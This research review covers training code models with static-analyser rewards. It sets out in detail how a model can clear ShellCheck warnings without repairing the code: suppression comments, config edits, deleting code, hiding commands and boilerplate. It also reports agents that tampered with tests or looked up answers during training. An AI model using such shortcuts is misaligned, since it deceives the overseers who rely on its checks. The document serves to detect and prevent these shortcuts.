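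OLMo's results are an example of this trade-off. Its quality score rose by 0.073, which adds about 0.037 to the reward at a weight of 0.5. Its correctness score fell by 0.088, which subtracts about 0.026 at a weight of 0.3. The two changes together raise the reward by about 0.01, even though the model solved fewer problems.

The best direct comparison of sums and gates comes from research on fast code, not static analysis. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to write correct, fast solutions to competition problems. The last column below counts correct solutions that rank among the fastest half of human submissions. All the rewards except the first used the same measure of speed.

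| Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of the two | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Gate: speed counts only if correct | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Single point for correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |

The summed reward lowered correctness by 11 points and still produced fewer fast solutions than either reward that required correctness. Chambon and colleagues explain that a sum gives partial credit to code that is fast but wrong. A second measure of speed gave the same ordering.

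REAL's sum did much less harm than this. One reason may be that wrong code is often fast, since skipping the work saves time, whereas using proper parameters in a query doesn't make it less likely to be correct. Yao and colleagues didn't try a gate, so it is unclear whether one would have improved their results. With ShellCheck, whether a gate helps probably depends on the rule. The usual repair for SC2115 doesn't conflict with correctness, but the easy repair for SC2086 sometimes does.

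### When nothing passes the gate

Under a strict gate, if none of the outputs for a task passes the tests, they all score zero and the group gives GRPO no training signal, however much their warnings differ. In one of Chambon and colleagues' runs, 40% to 50% of groups gave no signal at the start of training, so they sampled more answers per problem.

Another response is to make the gate gradual. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends multiplying the reward for good behaviour by *f* · σ(*f*), where *f* measures correctness and σ is the logistic function, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. A completely wrong answer still earns nothing for good behaviour, while the reward is multiplied by 0.31 for a half-correct answer and by 0.73 for a correct one. The paper warns that a model can still have nothing to learn from if the task is so hard that correctness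 is close to zero everywhere. The gradual gate also brings back some of the weakness of the sum, since a half-broken program again earns something for being clean.

The condition can also be weaker than passing every test. BitsAI-Fix requires only that the code compile before it counts a cleared warning. Posterior-GRPO, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), rewards preferred answers only if the code runs successfully. Because these conditions are easier to meet, more broken programs earn the reward.

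*SecureCodeRL* (2026) divides the test score into steps. A Python program gets 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This rewards partial progress by a model that rarely passes tests, but a program that prints one word and solves nothing already gets 0.6. The printing step would suit shell scripts badly, because many good ones move or delete files and print nothing, and this scheme would score them as failures.

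### Introducing the rewards in stages

Ouyang and colleagues changed the reward as the model improved. Training began with format, then brought in syntax, Pylint and finally execution, moving on each time the model's recent average passed a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. Results from Yao and colleagues give this order some support, since their quality reward levelled off before the test reward did. On one SafeSQL task, the model learned to pass parameters safely before it wrote the right query.

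Ouyang and colleagues also trained with the same four rewards added together from the start. On HumanEval, training on the sum lowered DiffuCoder's score from 0.652 to 0.573, while the staged version with the higher threshold ended at 0.646. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, the sum scored 0.065 and the staged version 0.138, against 0.134 without training. Staging therefore avoided most of the damage from the sum but hardly improved on the original model. For Qwen, the staged version reached 0.902 on HumanEval, compared with 0.872 for the sum and 0.915 for tests alone. These are single runs again, and only the larger DiffuCoder differences deserve much weight.

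SLMFix's reward is staged in a looser sense, shifting weight from validity to similarity as more repairs pass the validator. In both systems, the early stages are the easiest to satisfy without solving the task, and a model that stalls before reaching the tests has been trained only to get the form right.

A gate should work better for repairing warnings in a working script than for writing programs from scratch. The original script passes its tests, so most small patches will too, and groups in which every patch fails should be rare. However, under the gate in the example above, a patch that changes nothing still passes the tests and receives 0.5. Giving one point only when the tests pass and the warning is gone, as in the last row of Chambon and colleagues' results, avoids rewarding either that patch or one that breaks the script.

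## Using warnings as feedback, filter or training data

All the rewards described so far are used to update a model's weights, which requires access to the model and a training run. A developer using someone else's model can put an analyser's warnings in the prompt and use the analyser to reject bad patches. The developer can then train a smaller model on the patches that pass this filter.

### The feedback loop

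In a feedback loop, the analyser and the model take turns:

```
current = original script
repeat at most N times:
    warnings = analyse(current)
    if there are no warnings: stop
    proposal = model(current, warnings)
    if proposal is acceptable: current = proposal
return current
```

The repair loop stops when the analyser reports no warnings or after *N* rounds. The limit is necessary because a model may be unable to clear a false positive without damaging the code. Systems differ most in which patches they accept. Some accept whatever the model returns, while others require the patch to compile, pass tests or avoid new warnings.

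The simplest tool for shell scripts, shellcheck-gpt, makes a single pass and does not check the model's revision before accepting it. *Announcing shellcheck-gpt* (2023) explains that the tool runs ShellCheck on a script, sends the script and the warnings to an OpenAI model, and prints the revised version. With the option `-w`, it overwrites the original file instead. The README gives the same steps, and neither document mentions a second ShellCheck run. The announcement leaves users to rerun ShellCheck and test the result.

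Its demonstration uses almost the same playlist script as ShellCheck's manual, where the automatic patch only put quotes around `$f`. The model also corrected the message and rewrote the loop to use the file pattern `./*.m3u`. ShellCheck's patch had left both broken. However, each printed name now begins with `./`, which could confuse a program that reads the output. The README suggests applying ShellCheck's fixes first and leaving only the remaining warnings to the model.

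### How much the warnings help

A model may improve its code when asked to look again, even without warnings, so the useful comparison is between repair with and without the analyser's report. *Lightweight Yet Secure* makes this comparison on 400 PowerShell scripts with warnings from Microsoft's PSScriptAnalyzer. Given only the script, GPT-4o produced a version that passed the analyser in 29.5% of cases. With the analyser's report, it did so in 80.0%. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved only from 11.8% to 22.2%, so it evidently couldn't act on most of the report.

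Older and smaller models also had trouble finding faults without help. In *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024) asked four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters whether C programs contained particular memory faults. One model answered yes to most questions and another answered no to nearly all. The same models could repair many of these faults when given a report from Infer, Meta's open-source analyser.

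### What changes from round to round

Dolcetti and colleagues gave each model up to six rounds to repair programs that it or the others had written. Infer had issued 44 warnings about 28 of the 356 programs, and the model saw one warning at a time. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B each cleared 39 of the 44, Llama 3 8B cleared 29 and Gemma 7B cleared 24. After the first round, some models' code no longer compiled, so Infer couldn't analyse it, but some of those models fixed this in later rounds.

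In a separate experiment, the feedback was a failed test. Llama 3 70B, the best of the four models, repaired 92 of 155 incorrect programs, and its average number of failed tests levelled off after about two rounds. The lower success rate is unsurprising, since an Infer warning gives the line and type of fault, while a failed test shows only that the program gave a wrong result. But Dolcetti and colleagues checked the repairs prompted by Infer's warnings only by rerunning Infer, so it's unclear whether those programs still worked.

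Across the four models, Infer still reported 39 of the original warnings after repair, and manual inspection found that 38 of them were false positives. Only 5 of the original 44 warnings had been false, or 20 when counted once for each model. At least 18 of the 38 must therefore have been real at first, which suggests that the models fixed the faults but Infer still flagged the code. A loop that stops only when the report is clean would keep editing those programs.

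Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, allowed up to ten rounds and used a stricter acceptance check. GPT-4o wrote Python programs for 470 security-related tasks, then revised them using warnings from Pylint and the security linter Bandit. The prompt showed each warning beside the code it concerned. Each version of a program received a score:

fitness = −(total weight of its warnings) if it passes every test, otherwise −∞

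A security warning weighs 10, 20 or 30 according to its severity, and any Pylint message weighs 3. The loop keeps a proposal if its fitness is at least as high as the current version's. If both versions fail the tests, it keeps the one with the lower total weight. (The paper's pseudocode continues while fitness is above 0, which this formula never allows, so the condition should presumably be "below 0".)

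The table shows the results when the model saw all the warnings in every round.

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a Bandit warning | 44.74% | 14.25% |
| With a Pylint convention message | 84.21% | 12.28% |
| With a Pylint warning | 54.61% | 10.75% |
| With a Pylint error | 20.35% | 14.47% |
| Passing all tests | 38.16% | 47.81% |

By the third or fourth round, many programs had stopped improving, and by the tenth, the chance of a further improvement was below 10%. Showing the model one warning per round worked worse, leaving 32.60% of programs with a convention message. If the model addresses only one warning per round, ten rounds are too few for a program with more than ten warnings.

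The rise in working programs is not evidence that static analysis feedback improves correctness. The acceptance check never let a failing program replace one that passed its tests, so the share of working programs could not fall. The prompts also included details of failed tests, which probably account for much of the gain. More than half of the final programs still failed, and for those the loop only reduced warnings in broken code.

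The weights also let the loop accept some harmful changes. Removing eleven naming problems lowers the total by 33, so the loop would accept a proposal that did this even if it also added a severe security flaw with a weight of 30. Blyth and colleagues report that about 5% of proposals had more security flaws than the code they were meant to improve.

One of their examples shows why the tests are needed. A function counted the rows in a database table by pasting the table's name into a query, and Bandit warned of SQL injection. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`, and passed the name separately. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved, but the new query always fails with a syntax error because SQLite, the database in the example, accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names. As with the quotes around `$grep_opts`, the model applied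 the standard repair where it doesn't work.

Many repair loops have no check beyond the static analyser. Kadam's review of quality techniques includes two that accepted patches this way and didn't measure correctness. *LLMLOOP* (2026), a system for Java, sensibly runs the linter PMD only after the code has passed its tests or used up the rounds allowed for them.

Extra rounds also cost money. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares feedback loops to guidance that uses the analyser's report while the model is still writing. On the Python benchmark RiskyPy, this guidance raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The best loop reached 66.2% but used more than five times as many tokens.

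The same study found that when a warning contradicted the task, models tended to follow the warning and break the program. Two older Qwen models also often failed when a repair required restructuring the code. The paper therefore recommends using a capable model, choosing rules whose violations can be fixed with local changes, and removing warnings that conflict with the task.

### CORE: one model proposes and another ranks

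Where there are no tests, a second model can judge the patches. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) describes CORE, which Microsoft researchers built on this idea. The first model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, receives the flagged file, the warning and the analyser's documentation on fixing that type of fault, then writes ten candidate revisions. CORE reruns the analyser and discards any revision that still has the warning or doesn't parse.

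The second model, GPT-4, then compares each surviving revision with the original and scores it from 0 (strong reject) to 3 (strong accept). Under its instructions, it should reject unrelated changes, such as a new `print` statement or a renamed variable, but allow harmless ones, such as a deleted comment. Developers see the revisions in order of score.

Of 765 Python files with CodeQL warnings, 624 (82%) had at least one revision that passed the analyser. Wadhwa and colleagues then asked 15 Python developers to review every passing revision for 520 of the files.

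| Revisions that passed CodeQL | Number | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,397 | 1,076 (45%) |
| Scored "strong accept" by GPT-4 | 1,756 | 921 (52%) |
| Scored "weak accept" | 228 | 83 (36%) |
| Scored as a reject | 413 | 72 (17%) |

The reviewers rejected 1,321 of the revisions that satisfied the analyser, which was more than half. Using GPT-4 as a filter would have removed 341 of these, along with 72 acceptable ones, but about half of the remaining revisions would still have been unacceptable. Of the 520 files, 308 (59%) had at least one revision that passed the analyser, GPT-4 and a reviewer.

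The reviewers used the same instructions as GPT-4 and also rejected working code with unnecessary changes, so a rejected revision didn't necessarily break the program. The figures therefore measure whether a developer would want the patch. This standard is in some ways stricter than behaviour preservation, but it was applied less reliably because only one person judged each revision and nobody ran tests.

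### CodeCureAgent: deciding whether a warning is real

CORE tries to repair every warning, including false positives. CodeCureAgent (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), which repairs SonarQube warnings in Java code, first checks whether each warning needs a repair.

In one example, SonarQube reported a private field in a Java class as unused, and the recommended repair was to delete it. But the class used Lombok, a library that generates code, and the generated code needed the field. A later version of SonarQube recognises this case. ShellCheck's SC2034 warning has a similar problem with variables that a script uses indirectly.

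For each warning, an agent can read the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, search the project, and find every place that uses a given method or variable. It then assesses whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a repair is possible without breaking the program. If it judges the warning to be a false positive, a second agent adds a comment that suppresses the warning. Otherwise, the second agent writes a patch, which can cover several files.

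CodeCureAgent accepts a change only if it passes three checks:

1. The project builds.
2. SonarQube no longer reports the warning and reports no new ones.
3. The project's tests pass.

If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, within a limit of 40 steps. In one project, SonarQube warned that the code unpacked archives without limiting their size, which lets a small malicious file expand until it fills the disk. The agent's first patches had syntax errors. The next one compiled but repeated a piece of text, which caused a new warning. After the agent fixed that, two tests failed because their archives exceeded the new limit on compression. The agent raised the limit, and the patch passed. The tests showed that the limit was loose enough for normal archives, but they didn't check whether it was still strict enough to stop an attack.

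Joos and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects. The agent judged 696 of them real and 304 false, and 968 of its changes passed all three checks. One of the researchers then inspected 291 cases, one for each rule in the dataset. The last two columns count only cases where the verdict was right.

| Agent's verdict | Inspected | Verdict right | Passed all checks | Change correct |
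|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 191 | 186 | 178 | 170 |
| False positive | 100 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | 291 | 267 | 259 | 251 |

Human reviewers judged 86.3% of the results correct, about ten points below the 96.8% that passed the automatic checks. Most of the errors came from misjudging whether a warning was real, not from bad patches. In 19 of the 100 suppressions reviewed, the agent had silenced a real warning. The three checks cannot catch this mistake, because a suppression comment removes the warning without affecting the build or the tests. In the full set, 303 of the 304 suppressions passed the checks.

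When the agent correctly judged a warning to be real and its patch passed the checks, the patch was right in 170 of 178 cases. This is encouraging, but it depends on one person's judgement, and taking one case per rule gives rare rules as much weight as common ones.

Joos and colleagues also removed the checks one after another. Without the tests, the system accepted 9 changes that the full set of checks would have rejected. Without the tests and the SonarQube run, it accepted 123, and with no checks at all, 249. The tests made little difference partly because almost 88% of the warnings concerned code smells, and suppressing a warning can't make a test fail. Tests would probably matter more for ShellCheck's SC2086 warning.

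CORE, run on the same 1,000 warnings with the same language model, produced 676 repairs that passed the three checks. Suppressing false positives explains only part of the gap between CORE and CodeCureAgent. On the warnings that CodeCureAgent judged real, its pass rate was 95.6%, compared with 75.6% for CORE. CORE doesn't build the project or run its tests, so it can't correct a patch that fails either step. CodeCureAgent took an average of 4.4 minutes and 2.9 cents in model fees per warning, which is cheap enough to use on an existing backlog.

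### Building repair examples for PowerShell

A team with many warnings to repair may prefer its own small model. Yu and colleagues used ShellCheck to filter the examples for BashCoder-R1, but an analyser can also help create examples of repair. *Lightweight Yet Secure* does this for PowerShell with a method called PSSec.

The researchers ran PSScriptAnalyzer on about 50,000 public scripts. It flagged 26,579 and found no problems in the other 23,600. GPT-4o repaired each flagged script using the analyser's report. Each clean script served as its own repaired version, so that the small model would also learn to leave good code alone. Each training example gave the small model an original script and required it to produce the analyser's report and the repaired script without running the analyser.

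To check whether the repairs preserved behaviour, the researchers read the changes to 50 flagged and 50 clean scripts. They judged 48 of the flagged scripts and 49 of the clean ones to be correct. In both failures among the flagged scripts, GPT-4o had returned an empty script, which passed the analyser. One of the originals was several hundred lines long and needed only small changes, such as replacing abbreviated command names with full ones. In the one failure among the clean scripts, GPT-4o had replaced the script with a comment saying that it remained unchanged.

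The researchers considered this much noise acceptable. If the same 4% applied to all the flagged scripts, more than 1,000 examples would train the model to repair a script by deleting it. A sample of 50 is too small to give a precise rate, but rejecting any repair much shorter than its original would have caught these failures with little extra computation.

The table shows the share of 2,000 other scripts that had no remaining warnings after each system had processed them.

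| System | Clean scripts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, script only | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with rule documentation | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o with PSScriptAnalyzer's report | 93.5% |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | 77.6% |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 87.8% |

Some of the test scripts were clean to begin with, which inflates these scores. If the proportion of clean scripts was the same as in the training data, a program that changed nothing would score about 47%. The scores also don't measure whether the repaired scripts still worked.

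A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to clear many warnings that GPT-4o missed when given only the script. The smaller model needed training on worked examples before reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped that step, its output soon became unusable and they stopped the run.

GPT-4o with the analyser's report still did best, and running PSScriptAnalyzer took only about 1% of that system's total time. The saving therefore comes from replacing the large model, and there is little reason to make a small model work without the analyser. A small model that also received the report might do better still.

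### Finding problems for which the analyser has no rule

A model trained on an analyser's output might learn only to imitate its rules. In *MetaLint*, Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by including a description of one rule in every prompt. The model had to report the lines that broke that rule and ignore all other problems. The Python labels came from Ruff, a linter with more than 800 rules, and the training data covered 50 of them.

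The model was first trained on about 53,000 labelled examples. In the second stage, it wrote five answers to each prompt, and a program scored each answer by how well the lines it reported matched those Ruff reported. When two answers had clearly different scores, the model was trained to produce answers more like the higher-scoring one.

The test used 536 examples based on 15 recommended Python practices that Ruff doesn't check. One is to choose random items with the `secrets` module when security matters. A simple rule can't enforce this, because the ordinary `random` module is fine for a game but unsafe for generating a password. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The F-score combines the share of violations found with the share of reports that were correct.

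| Training | Violations found | F-score | F-score for exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 25.9% | 8.8% |
| Labelled examples | 8.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Labelled examples, then preferences | 70.4% | 70.4% | 25.0% |

The model learned to find problems that the analyser has no rule for, but only after the second stage. Training it only to imitate the labels made it worse on new rules, probably because it memorised the rules it had seen.

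The model still needs a person to describe each new rule. Naik and colleagues trained another version on the same code with only a general instruction to find quality problems, and it scored zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair because an answer counted only if it identified the right type of violation, which the general instruction never named. But neither version's results show that a model can discover a new type of fault by itself.

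False positives are a more serious limit. The model wrongly reported a violation in 24.5% of the examples that had none, so it would be a poor filter, rejecting about a quarter of good patches. GPT-4o did this in 9.7% of those examples and found almost as many of the real violations. A version of the model that reasoned before answering lowered the false positive rate to 5.1% but found only 49.6% of the violations.

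MetaLint finds faults in Python and Java code but does not repair them. Given only a description of the fault, a similar model for shell scripts could catch broken repairs that ShellCheck accepts, such as `grep "$grep_opts"`.

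## How a model can clear a warning without repairing the code

ShellCheck accepts `grep "$grep_opts"` even though the quotes break the command. Several other kinds of edit also clear a warning without repairing the fault. The short script below can illustrate five of them. It takes a list of directories, given as full paths, and deletes the temporary files in each:

```
for dir in "$@"; do
    cd "$dir"
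    rm -f ./*.tmp
done
```

ShellCheck reports SC2164 because `cd` may fail. If the first directory is missing, the script stays in the directory where the user started it and deletes the temporary files there. A good repair is `cd "$dir" || continue`, which skips the missing directory.

The table compares this repair with five edits that also clear the warning. The last column lists published results from models trained on feedback from an analyser or compiler.

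| Edit | If the first directory is missing | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the directory | Cleans the others | (good repair) |
| Add a suppression comment | Deletes files in the wrong place | No published case |
| Delete the loop | Cleans nothing | Yes |
| Hide the name `cd` in a variable | Deletes files in the wrong place | No published case |
| Exit if `cd` fails | Cleans nothing | Unclear |
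| Ignore the failure of `cd` | Deletes files in the wrong place | Only similar cases |

### Suppression comments and changed settings

One added line silences the rule:

```
    # shellcheck disable=SC2164
    cd "$dir"
```

According to ShellCheck's manual, a `disable` comment applies to the command or block that follows it. If it comes before the script's first command, it applies to the whole file, and `disable=all` turns off every rule. Other comments can clear warnings less obviously. `extended-analysis=false` turns off the data-flow analysis that some checks need, and `source=/dev/null` makes ShellCheck skip a file that the script loads. `shell=ksh` overrides the shell named on the first line, which can clear warnings about features that other shells lack.

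An agent with access to the file system can also clear a warning without editing the script, by putting `disable=SC2164` in a `.shellcheckrc` file or adding an option to the `SHELLCHECK_OPTS` environment variable.

Running ShellCheck where the model can't reach it prevents this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same precaution for a coding model trained on tests. The training program evaluated each patch in a separate environment, so the model's changes to its own environment could not carry over directly. For a Bash script, the program could copy the repaired file into a clean container with a fixed version of ShellCheck and run:

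```
env -u SHELLCHECK_OPTS shellcheck --norc --shell=bash \
    --extended-analysis=true repaired.sh
```

This takes some computing time for every patch. The `--norc` option also makes ShellCheck ignore the project's settings, which may specify where to find files the script loads or turn off a rule for a good reason. Replacing `--norc` with `--rcfile` and a saved copy of the original settings keeps them in effect. A fixed version of ShellCheck also lacks later corrections to the rules, so the team has to update it between training runs.

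None of these options makes ShellCheck ignore a `disable` comment. The training program can instead reject any patch that adds one, or remove these comments from the original and patched scripts before it counts warnings. Both methods take little computing time, but neither gives credit for a comment that correctly suppresses a false positive.

### How people use suppressions

Suppressing warnings is normal practice among programmers. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint. The projects contain 6.7 million lines of code, so this is 1.1 suppressions per thousand lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. More than a third of the suppressions concerned naming and other conventions, and 18.4% concerned code that catches too broad a range of errors. These figures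 exclude warnings that 26 of the projects turned off in settings files.

Hu and colleagues studied why people suppress warnings by examining commits and asking developers. They also read students' explanations for leaving warnings from Checkstyle, PMD and ESLint unfixed in Java and JavaScript projects.

| Reason | All warnings | Python projects only |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 34.4% | 30.6% |
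| Developer's decision | 26.8% | 48.5% |
| Badly configured analyser | 21.1% | 0% |
| Misleading message | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Fault in someone else's code | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Unknown | 4.8% | 10.7% |

False positives were the most common reason for suppressing warnings overall, but more than half of those warnings came from students. In addition, 51 of the false positives occurred because a parser could not read newer JavaScript. In the Python projects, developers more often agreed with the warning but decided not to act on it, usually because they preferred their own coding conventions. A model that imitates human suppressions would therefore learn to silence many correct warnings.

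Suppressions can also remain after they are no longer needed. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied in detail, 952 of 1,873 suppressions hid no warning, sometimes because a developer had fixed the fault but left the comment. A comment that covers a whole file can also hide new faults, and one such comment hid three warnings at first and 56 more later. A training program can check each new suppression by removing it and rerunning the analyser. If no warning appears, the suppression is useless.

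### Why a total ban backfires

If a warning is a false positive and the reward rejects every new suppression, the model gets no reward for leaving the correct code unchanged. Training therefore favours any change that clears the warning, even one that breaks the code, as quoting would in the Tor Project's script.

Abramov (2025), in *Suppressions of Suppressions*, describes a compromise similar to one that Facebook used. The team that maintains the linter's settings chooses certain rules, and an extra lint rule reports any attempt to suppress them. A determined programmer can suppress the extra rule too, so Abramov relies on code review and suggests blocking such a change until a responsible team approves it.

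A training program could use the same kind of list to forbid suppressions of SC2115 and SC2068, whose documentation lists no exceptions, and allow them for SC2034 and SC2086. The allowed suppressions still need a check, or the model will silence every unused-variable warning. People could label the false positives in the training set, and the program could reward suppression only for those. This takes expert time, and judging warnings is difficult, as CodeCureAgent's mistaken suppressions showed. A simpler option is to drop the known false positives from the training set, forbid all suppressions during training, and let people handle suppressions when the model is in use.

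The scope of a suppression also matters. Joos and colleagues told their agent to prefer a comment that silences every rule on one line over an annotation that silences one rule throughout a method or class, because the annotation could hide faults in code that developers add later. A ShellCheck comment can be narrower than both and silence one rule for one command. A training program that allows suppressions can require this form and reject `disable=all`.

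No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often coding agents add suppressions without being told to. CodeCureAgent's figures don't answer this, because Joos and colleagues designed it to suppress any warning that it judged false. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the effect of suppression comments already in the code, but not how often agents write new ones. Agents read similar amounts of text on cleaner and messier versions of a project whether or not the researchers had removed the existing comments. Counting the suppressions that agents add and remove in public commits would be a simple way to measure how often they do this.

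### Deleting the flagged code

If the model deletes the whole loop, ShellCheck has nothing left to report. Deleting code is the best-documented shortcut in training. Yao and colleagues saw it with an analyser, and Sun and colleagues saw it with a compiler. SLMFix's validator-only reward may have encouraged it too.

Models also often delete code without being trained to. When Wynter asked Claude models to review and fix a change without help from a checker, the small, medium and large models got rid of the defect by deleting the new feature in 13, 31 and 44 of 125 runs, respectively. The defect was gone in 80% of the large model's runs and 72% of the medium model's, but it was gone with the feature's files still there in 45% and 47%. A reward based only on whether the defect was gone would have favoured the large model, which deleted the feature more often.

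Wynter's checker also reports deleted files. When given both its findings and this report, the same models removed the feature in 7, 2 and 0 runs. The deletion check added 13% to 42% to the cost per change, partly because agents needed more attempts. It also missed some removals. In 21 Python repairs across all the set-ups Wynter compared, the agent kept the file but deleted the behaviour the change was meant to add, such as input validation.

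A program could list the commands and functions in the original shell script and reject any patch that drops one. This check would also reject some good repairs, such as replacing `for f in $(ls *.m3u)` with `for f in ./*.m3u`, which properly removes the call to `ls`.

Counting new warnings catches careless deletions. If the model deletes only the `cd` line, ShellCheck reports that `dir` is now unused. But the count can penalise a good repair. ShellCheck can't apply most of its rules to a script it can't parse, so repairing a syntax error may reveal a dozen older warnings. The training program should compare counts only when both versions parse. Even then, a correct patch can trigger a new false positive, as the proposed repair to Bitcoin Core's signature check did.

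Limiting edit size makes it harder to delete a long block, but the most harmful edits to this script are small. The suppression comment adds one line and ` || true` adds eight characters, while a proper array repair for `grep $grep_opts` changes several lines. A size limit therefore makes some of the other shortcuts more attractive, and it works only when combined with checks that catch them.

### Hiding the fault from the analyser

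A model can also keep the faulty command and write it in a form that the rule doesn't recognise:

```
go="cd"
for dir in "$@"; do
    "$go" "$dir"
    rm -f ./*.tmp
done
```

The rule matches a command named `cd`, and here the name appears only when the script runs. The loop still does what it did before. `eval`, which runs text as a command, has a similar effect. Changing `rm $file` to `eval "rm $file"` clears SC2086 because the variable is now inside quotes, but the shell still splits the file name. It also executes any commands in the name, so the new version is more dangerous.

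A model can also clear a warning by moving the flagged line to a second file and loading that file with `source`, because ShellCheck doesn't report on loaded files by default. Running ShellCheck on every file that the patch creates or changes prevents this and takes little extra compute.

Another way to avoid a warning is to replace the `[` command with `test` or `\[`. ShellCheck's manual suggests this for unusual conditions because the tool checks `[` more strictly than the shell does. The replacement is useful to a programmer whose condition is correct, but a model could use it to leave a mistyped condition unfixed.

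A training program can reject patches that add `eval` or a command whose name is in a variable. Some scripts need these constructions, for example to choose between two compression programs, so the filter will also reject a few good patches. No published case shows a model learning to hide code from ShellCheck during training. Few people write commands like `"$go" "$dir"`, so a model will rarely try them, and this shortcut is probably less likely to appear than deletion. An agent that can rerun ShellCheck many times within one attempt has more chances to find it.

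### Standard repairs and boilerplate

The usual repair for SC2164 is `cd "$dir" || exit`, which suits a script that works in one directory. In this loop, it stops the script at the first missing directory, so the later ones aren't cleaned. As with the quotes around `$grep_opts`, the model has applied standard advice where it doesn't fit. BitsAI-Fix drifted towards patches that satisfied the compiler and linter, and these may have included repairs like this one, but Li and colleagues don't say which kinds of bad patch became more common.

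Boilerplate is harder to detect:

```
    cd "$dir" || true
```

ShellCheck treats the failure as handled, although `true` does nothing. Adding `set -e` as the last line of the script also clears the warning, even though the command runs too late to affect the loop.

Both edits leave the script's behaviour in the loop unchanged, so a test that compares the repaired script with the original will pass them, however many inputs it uses. Rejecting every new `|| true` would work here, but it would also block legitimate uses. In a script with `set -e`, for example, a search that finds nothing counts as a failure and stops the script, so a programmer may add `|| true` to let it continue.

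There are no published cases of a model learning to add `|| true` to satisfy an analyser. The closest results are from Steenhoek and colleagues, whose models learned to repeat assertions and comments when trained on static quality rules. DiffuCoder got worse when rewarded for code that merely parses, but Ouyang and colleagues don't trace the decline to a particular shortcut, so it may have another cause.

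### Tests and a second analyser

One test would accept `|| continue` and reject all five bad edits. It runs the script from a folder that contains a temporary file and gives it a missing directory followed by a real one. Afterwards, the file in the starting folder should still be there, and the real directory should contain no temporary files. If every directory exists, the test catches only the edit that deletes the loop.

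Most of the effort in testing a repair goes into choosing and setting up the right conditions. ShellCheck's rules can help because each describes a failure. A test for SC2164 needs a missing directory, and a test for SC2086 needs a file name with a space. A developer could write one template for each rule and adapt it to many scripts, though someone still has to decide whether a script should stop or continue after a failure.

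An analyser not used in training can expose code that satisfies the training analyser's rules without fixing the problem. Python has many analysers to choose from, but shell scripts have fewer suitable ones. A partial substitute is to reserve some of ShellCheck's optional rules for evaluation. One of them reports uppercase variables that the script never sets, so it would catch a model that deletes `foo=42` and leaves the misspelled `"$FOO"` in place. However, this rule uses the same parser as the main rules and obeys the same suppression comments, so it isn't a fully independent check.

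A second analyser also adds its own false positives, and it may have no rule for the fault in question. In Wynter's experiment, nine free tools with standard settings together found only 8 of the 31 planted defects. Many of those defects broke project-specific rules, which general tools are unlikely to cover. The second tool is an independent check only while its results don't influence training. If a team repeatedly chooses the model version that scores best on it, the team is optimising for that score too.

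### Detecting reward hacking in code

Researchers have also tried to detect reward hacking by examining how a model reached its result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports hacking during real training that used tests as the reward. Some agents looked up the original fix online or in the project's history, and others altered the tests or the program that ran them. Agents that retrieved a published solution passed the tests in 72.34% of attempts, compared with 59.99% overall. Tampering with the test program was more common, but those attempts passed less often than average.

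The team added a monitor that read each agent's commands, file changes and network requests, and penalised suspicious patterns. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new tricks, and the team added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected hack | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected hack | 28.57% | 0.56% |
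| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored model looks better if judged only by the total. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the hacking figures, so any trick it doesn't detect counts as a clean pass. The same kind of monitor could be used with an analyser reward to flag edits to `.shellcheckrc` or repeated attempts to find a wording that ShellCheck accepts. Storing and reading every attempt adds to the cost of training.

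Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a record of model tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs over 25 scenarios. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a French news report on the tracker, gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A language model can also detect hacks. In training the Beam model, a language model judged patches that had passed the tests, and successful hacks received no reward. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) measured how well such detection works in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contained a hack, and had three software engineers review them. On a score that combines missed hacks and false alarms, GPT-5.2,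 the best detector they tried, got 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared several. Newer models may do better, and GRPO already produces groups of attempts that a detector could compare.

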